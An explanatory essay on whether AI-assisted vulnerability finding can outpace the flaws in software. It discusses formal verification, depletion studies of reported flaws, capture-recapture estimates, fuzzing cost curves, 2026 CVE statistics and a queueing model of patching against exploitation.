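This finding is about the strength of the evidence, not how well the methods work. Google had tracked the fall in Android's reported flaws for six years, while the no-crash proofs were a few weeks old when Lbath and colleagues graded them. The grading also gives more weight to counts of flaws than to mathematical guarantees. A checked proof rules out a crash, for the inputs it covers, more firmly than any trend in Android's reports could. The proofs get a low grade because nobody has yet measured whether the verified libraries suffer fewer attacks, and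 because the only report comes from the company that sells the model.

The "strong" grade has a weakness too, because it rests on one company's figures for its own product, which the same company confirmed by repeating the measurement each year. Nobody has tested any of the 15 defenses against attackers who use AI. This matters less for memory safety than for barriers. A length check stops a caption that is too long, however clever its author is, but an AI attacker that keeps trying may find a way around a barrier that used to be too much trouble to bypass.

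A project choosing today can still reasonably follow the grades, because writing new code in a memory-safe language and limiting unneeded features are likely to be worthwhile whether or not AI verification works as well as hoped.

### Could secure construction become as easy to check as a crash?

For some kinds of flaw, an automatic check can now show whether software was built securely, with a result at least as clear as a crash. Rust's compiler accepts or rejects a program in seconds or minutes, and a proof checker does the same for a proof, though long proofs take more time. Developers can therefore train models on both kinds of result, as they do on crashes.

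For memory errors, AI could plausibly make secure construction as easy to check as flaw-finding, and much of that is already true for new Rust code. The remaining obstacles are unsafe blocks, the huge amount of existing C code, and the work of writing proofs for programs much larger than a library, all of which look solvable with enough effort.

Flaws that depend on what people want are harder to remove. A proof checker can confirm that only an invoice's owner can open it, but somebody first has to write that rule and remember that the accountant needs access too. AI can help test such a specification. One model could try to write an obviously bad program that still satisfies it, such as the caption function that rejects everything. If the checker, which runs automatically, accepts the program, the specification is too weak. The same method can also show that a specification is too strict,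 because a good program will fail it.

That would catch many careless specifications, but it can't supply a rule that nobody thought of. If the company never considered what should happen to invoices after a customer closes her account, there may be no way for any of the models involved to distinguish the bad program from the good one. Somebody at the company still has to notice the question and answer it.

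## Telling whether fewer flaws remain

A count of fixed flaws doesn't show whether software has become safer, because it leaves out the flaws nobody has found and the ones added in the meantime. Suppose the maintainer of the image library fixed 12 flaws last year and 40 this year. The library may be safer because those 40 flaws are gone, or more dangerous because her contributors used AI to write far more code. The count may also have risen because people looked harder.

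Counts of published vulnerabilities can be misleading. After researchers disclosed a severe flaw called Heartbleed in OpenSSL in 2014, far more work went into the library, and by the end of 2016 its developers had found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities. Judged by that count alone, OpenSSL would seem to have got worse in the years when its developers did most to improve it.

### The balance of flaws

What the maintainer wants to know follows from a simple sum:

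flaws next month = flaws now + flaws introduced − flaws truly removed

A fix counts here only if it removes the cause of the flaw. Lbath and colleagues cite a study of 4,080 security fixes in which about 7% failed to remove the flaw completely, and unreviewed AI patches can fail much more often. The table uses invented numbers and starts with 1,000 flaws and 60 fixes a month.

| Situation | Introduced per month | Truly removed per month | Change per month |
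|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of fixes hold | 20 | 54 | −34 |
| Three times as much new code, same flaw rate | 60 | 54 | +6 |
| As above, but only 70% of fixes hold | 60 | 42 | +18 |
| Three times as much code, 90% of fixes hold, and review before release catches 80% of new flaws | 12 | 54 | −42 |

In the first row, the flaws are gone after about 29 months. In the second, the maintainers publish just as many fixes, but the number of remaining flaws grows. They would need 67 fixes a month to keep it level. An outsider who saw only the 60 monthly fixes couldn't tell which of the four rows applied.

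The first row is probably too hopeful, because it rests on the assumption that the last flaw is as easy to find as the first. If the maintainers instead remove 5.4% of the remaining flaws each month, they still remove 54 in the first month, but fewer as the flaws become scarce. After 29 months about 500 are left, and the total eventually settles near 370, where removals equal the 20 new flaws added each month. With three times as much new code, it settles near 1,110. On this assumption, a program that people keep changing never runs out of flaws, and the number that remain depends on both the share removed each month and how many the new code adds.

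### Whether software runs out of flaws

People have argued for more than twenty years about whether software flaws are sparse or plentiful. If they are sparse, each one a defender removes leaves attackers with noticeably fewer to find, but if they are plentiful, attackers just use another.

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (presented in 2004, published in 2005), Rescorla looked for signs that the supply of flaws was shrinking. He took 1,391 vulnerabilities from a US government index, used the oldest affected version to estimate when each had entered the code, and checked whether people found fewer as the code aged. He saw no clear decline in Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 or Red Hat Linux 7.0. When he grouped the flaws by the year they were introduced, from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a convincing decline. Even his most favorable analysis implied that half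 of the flaws would still be undiscovered after about two and a half years.

He drew an uncomfortable conclusion from this. Publishing a flaw lets attackers use it against everyone who hasn't installed the fix. Keeping quiet avoids that cost unless an attacker finds the same flaw, in which case there is also a period of secret attacks. Publishing therefore pays only if

chance of rediscovery > cost of public attacks / (cost of public attacks + cost of secret attacks)

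If public attacks cost $1 million and earlier secret attacks would add $200,000, publishing a flaw is worthwhile only if the chance that attackers would otherwise find it exceeds 83%. With a nearly endless supply of flaws, that chance would be close to zero. Rescorla suggested moving some effort from finding flaws to patching and recovery. His argument is weaker now because several people with similar AI models tend to find the same flaw, so staying silent is unlikely to keep it secret. He also noted that faster patching would make publication more attractive.

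He found no clear decline, but his groups of flaws were small and his dates rough, so he could have missed one. Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Milk or Wine*, used better data on a single system, OpenBSD, whose developers had long made security a priority. They traced each of 140 vulnerabilities to the version that introduced it. Of these, 87 were already there when the 7.5-year study period began, and reports of them fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. Using a statistical model, they estimated that people had found 67.6% of the original flaws, which would leave about 42.

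The decline was real but slow. Half of the old flaws that people eventually reported had survived for at least 2.6 years. Ozment (2005), in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, had expected a faster decline, but later added a note that in the larger data set, depletion started later and was slower.

*Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox. Both programs became less vulnerable over time, but newer code wasn't necessarily safer than older code. The improvement therefore seems to have come from removing old flaws, and it may not continue if a project suddenly adds much more code.

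All of these studies counted reports, but none could measure how hard people had searched. Reports may fall because flaws are running out or because finders have lost interest. Curl received a single report in July 2026, but only because it had stopped accepting them. The Firefox data end in 2020. Six years later, a search with Mythos Preview led Mozilla to fix 271 vulnerabilities in one version. Some of those were surely introduced after 2020, but a long decline in reports evidently doesn't prove that few flaws are left, since the current tools may just have found most of what they can.

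### Estimating the flaws nobody has found

There is a way to estimate the unknown remainder, which biologists use to count fish. Suppose two AI models search the image library independently and each finds 20 flaws. If 16 are the same, then the second model found 80% of the flaws that the first one did. If it also found about 80% of all flaws, the library has 25. Together the models found 24, so about one is left. If only 4 are the same, the estimate is 100, and 64 are left. In general,

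total flaws ≈ (found by A × found by B) / found by both

The method fails if the searches aren't independent. Two similar models may find the same easy flaws and miss the same hard ones, which makes the estimate too low. A small overlap is therefore good evidence that many flaws remain, while a large one is weaker evidence that few do. The maintainer would learn more by comparing an AI model with a fuzzer or a human expert than by running two versions of Claude.

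Studies of rediscovery apply the same idea to whole industries. RAND, an American research institute, examined a private collection of flaws that their holders had kept secret between 2002 and 2016. According to CyberScoop, others had found 0.87% of them after 90 days, 5.7% after a year and 40% after 14 years. If the collection was typical, the public found about 5.7% of existing flaws each year, which implies that about 17 times as many existed as were found. At a constant rate of 5.7% a year, others would have found 56% of the collection after 14 years. The actual figure of 40% suggests that some of the flaws were much harder to find than others.

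RAND's rate probably understates how often others find the same flaw. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, 2017) counts only flaws that others independently discovered and disclosed, so it misses second finders who also kept quiet. People who stockpile flaws may also favor obscure ones that will last. The flaws in RAND's collection survived for 6.9 years on average, according to *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* (Herr and Ablon, 2017).

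*Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery* (Schneier, 2017) estimates a much higher rate, with at least two parties independently discovering 15 to 20% of vulnerabilities within a year. For Android, the rate reached 20% within 90 days. By the same rough reasoning, the supply of flaws would be only five to seven times a year's discoveries. The two estimates come from different kinds of flaw, so they needn't conflict. Both predate AI search, and nobody has repeated either study with current tools.

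### The rising cost of the next flaw

Even if a program has a finite number of flaws, finding the last ones may take too much computing time. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, ran two of the best fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time in total. Each additional vulnerability took exponentially longer to find than the one before. Reid (2020), in a summary also called *Fuzzing*, quotes their comparison with collecting baseball cards, where the first few new cards come easily and each further one takes more packs.

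Twice as many machines can find the same flaws in about half the time. But finding new flaws at a steady rate takes exponentially more machines, as Böhme explained in a talk at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics. If each doubling finds ten more flaws, going from 512 machines to 1,024 finds no more than going from one to two, and a thousandfold increase finds only 100 in all. Anderson's model of testing has the same pattern.

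The result is good news for a defender who has already searched hard, because an attacker has to spend far more to find something new. It is less reassuring when search keeps getting cheaper. In their cost projections, Lbath and colleagues assume that the price of AI work soon settles into a 4.7-fold fall each year, so the amount of work the same money buys doubles a little over twice a year. In the example, a fixed budget would then find about 22 more flaws every year while the price kept falling, and the supply of flaws would seem not to run out.

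But Böhme and Falk studied fuzzers, which try inputs more or less at random. An AI model reads the code and can go straight to a flaw that a fuzzer would need centuries to hit. A new kind of tool can therefore start a new curve, with many easy findings at first. It is still unclear whether AI's curve will then flatten as the fuzzers' did.

### What the 2026 records show

New CVE records reached 89,749 by the end of October 2026, more than double the number a year earlier. The monthly number rose from 4,302 in January to 16,949 in October. Hendrix and Faler cite a report that the year's total passed 100,000 on 13 November.

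The share of records rated high or critical in severity also rose, from 46% in 2025 to 56% in the four months from July 2026. Lbath and colleagues found a similar rise when they kept the mix of issuers fixed, so a change in who issues the records can't explain it. But records that credit an AI system had about the same share of serious flaws as other records from the same issuers, so there is no sign that AI finds worse flaws than people do.

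Records that list an AI system as the finder rose from 268 in all of 2025 to 2,290 in ten months of 2026. That is still under 3% of the total, but the true share must be higher because most records list no tool. Two-thirds of the increase came from six issuers, including GitHub, Oracle, Microsoft and the Linux kernel project, which counts almost any kernel bug as a possible vulnerability.

None of these figures measures how many flaws exist. Suppose a program starts with 1,000 flaws and its programmers add 100 a year. In the first year people find 50 and fix them all, leaving 1,050. In the second year AI helps them find 400, of which they fix 300, leaving 850. The number of flaws recorded each year has risen eightfold, but the program has fewer flaws. It may still be more dangerous for a while, because 100 of the remaining flaws are known and unfixed.

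A flaw's age helps show whether reports are rising because people are finding more flaws or because code contains more of them. Lbath and colleagues counted a 6- to 11-fold rise in reports of severe flaws at least ten years old. That rise has to come from more or better searching, because programmers wrote the code before AI assistants existed. It doesn't show whether today's code is worse. The evidence is also incomplete, because the age is known for most kernel flaws but for only 2 to 3% of the others.

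Lbath and colleagues have so far seen no sign that flaws are running out in the code they could date, but in the first months of a new kind of search, a large finite supply looks the same as an endless one. If a program has 1,000 old flaws and people find 100 a month, the monthly count stays at 100 for ten months and then drops to zero. Mythos Preview had existed publicly for only about seven months when these records ended.

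### Two forecasts of how the surge ends

Some practitioners that Lbath and colleagues cite expect the surge to end once people have searched the existing code. The strongest version of the argument is that people are working through decades of old mistakes for the first time with a tool that can read all the code, and they only have to do this once. Afterwards, developers have to search only the changes, which takes little work, and they can do it before release. If attackers use similar models, that search also removes the flaws they would have found. The last row of the table of balances shows how this could work: even with three times as much new code, the total number of flaws falls faster than before, provided that review stops four out of five new flaws and the fixers keep up.

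OpenBSD's history supports this forecast, and so does the report that fixes now outnumber new bug reports in one part of Linux. Torvalds sees signs of a peak. Others expect more trouble first, but they may still agree that the surge will end. A post by Anthropic's Jason Clinton, titled "they are going to get a lot worse before they get better", is one of those that Lbath and colleagues cite for the expected end of the surge.

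Lbath and colleagues also drew up their own scenario. The number of records that credit an AI system had been growing 8.8-fold a year, with a plausible range from 5.3 to 14.8. In the scenario, that growth slows until the number peaks when three practitioners expect it to, and the number then halves every 10 to 24 months, based on what happened after the first use of fuzzing and of systematic audits. The scenario takes the date of the peak from the practitioners, so it isn't evidence that they are right, but it does show that the decline could be slow. A project that receives 80 reports a month at the peak would take 20 to 48 months to fall to 20 a month.

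The opposing view is that fixing bugs one at a time never brings a codebase close to running out of them, because each search is limited by the model that runs it. Curl's maintainers had fixed hundreds of bugs found by earlier AI tools, and newer scans still found more. If each generation of models reveals flaws that the last one missed, old code will always need more fixes. Meanwhile, AI writes more new code, some fixes fail, and the number of people reviewing them doesn't grow. Anthropic reported flaws in open-source software far faster than maintainers patched them, so better search mostly added to the backlog of unpatched flaws.

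Both forecasts could come true for different software. A browser maker with paid staff can search every change before release and fix what it finds. A volunteer project can't stop strangers from sending it reports, and a device that gets no updates keeps all its flaws. The argument that repair never catches up is strongest for projects that rely on fixing alone. If a project writes new code in Rust or removes features nobody needs, it adds fewer flaws and no longer has to remove the old ones one by one.

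### A queue of open flaws

Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, add attackers to the balance. In their April model, flaws wait in a queue until someone patches them or an attacker exploits them:

open flaws next = open flaws now + arrivals − patched − exploited

The number of open flaws can't fall below zero. Arrivals include both newly created and newly discovered flaws. In the simplest version, the defender patches at a fixed rate, while attacks grow in proportion to the number of open flaws. AI multiplies the rates by four, either for both sides or for the attackers alone.

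| | Arrivals | Patches the defender can make | Exploits in the paper | Exploits that would balance the queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5 | 2.5 | 2.06 | 2.5 |
| AI on both sides | 20 | 10 | 8.24 | 10 |
| AI for attackers only | 20 | 2.5 | 13.23 | 17.5 |

As a check, the last column gives arrivals minus patches, which should equal exploits once the queue stops growing, because flaws then leave as fast as they arrive. The published exploit numbers are somewhat lower, possibly because the calculation uses discrete time steps, but the pattern is the same. When both sides speed up equally, the number of open flaws doesn't change, and four times as many exploits succeed in the same period. According to the paper's introduction, exploits can rise more than proportionally even then, but its example shows a proportional rise.

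In the model, spare patching capacity also reduces exploits. With 100 arrivals per period, raising the defender's capacity from 100 patches to 200 reduces exploits from 6.79 to 0.29.

These results depend on strong assumptions. In the model, all flaws are equally serious, and each one leaves the queue when it is first exploited, although attackers can use a real flaw for years. Every unpatched flaw is eventually attacked, whereas attackers never exploit most real flaws. The most important assumption is that new flaws keep arriving at the same rate forever. This means the supply never runs out, which is the point the two forecasts disagree about. If the flaws came from a fixed stock of old ones, making everything four times faster would make the same attacks happen sooner and end sooner.

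Yun and colleagues compared a fuller version of the model with data on 4,410 real flaws in 260 open-source projects from December 2016 to May 2024. It closely reproduced the number of open flaws, but only after they divided the period into segments and fitted each one separately, so the match shows that the model can describe the past but not that it can predict. The data include dates of reports and fixes but not of attacks, so the part of the model about exploits remains untested. Still, in a simulation based on these records, a defender who varied the patching effort as conditions changed cut the average number of open flaws by more than 90% without a larger budget.

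### Signs that would tell the forecasts apart

The number of CVE records will be a poor guide, because it can fall when finders get bored and rise when they buy a better model. The time from disclosure to attack, which has stayed steady so far, measures the speed of attackers rather than the supply of flaws. These measurements would say more:

| Measurement | If the surge is passing | If repair keeps falling behind |
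|---|---|---|
| Reports of severe flaws at least ten years old | Fall while people search as hard as before | Stay high |
| Search of one unchanged version with each new model | Each model finds far fewer flaws than the last | Each model finds about as many again |
| Overlap between finders who use different methods | Grows | Stays small |
| Confirmed flaws without a lasting fix | Become fewer and more recent | Become more numerous and older |
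| Flaws per million lines of new code, for the same search effort | Fall faster than the amount of code grows | Stay level while the code grows |

Most ways to tell whether fewer flaws remain require information that few people publish. Lbath and colleagues ask people who find flaws to state how many programs and reports each result comes from, and want CVE records to name the tool that found the flaw. Without knowing how thoroughly a program has been searched, nobody can tell whether it has few known flaws because few exist or because it was barely searched.

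The maintainer of the image library can make the second measurement herself. She keeps a copy of one old version and spends $500 searching it whenever a much better model appears, counting only the flaws she didn't already know about. If three models in a row find 30, 12 and 4, that version is probably running out of flaws that AI can find. If they find 30, 28 and 33, she has fixed a lot but still doesn't know how many are left. She would then do better to spend next year's money on replacing the code that reads captions than on another round of fixes.
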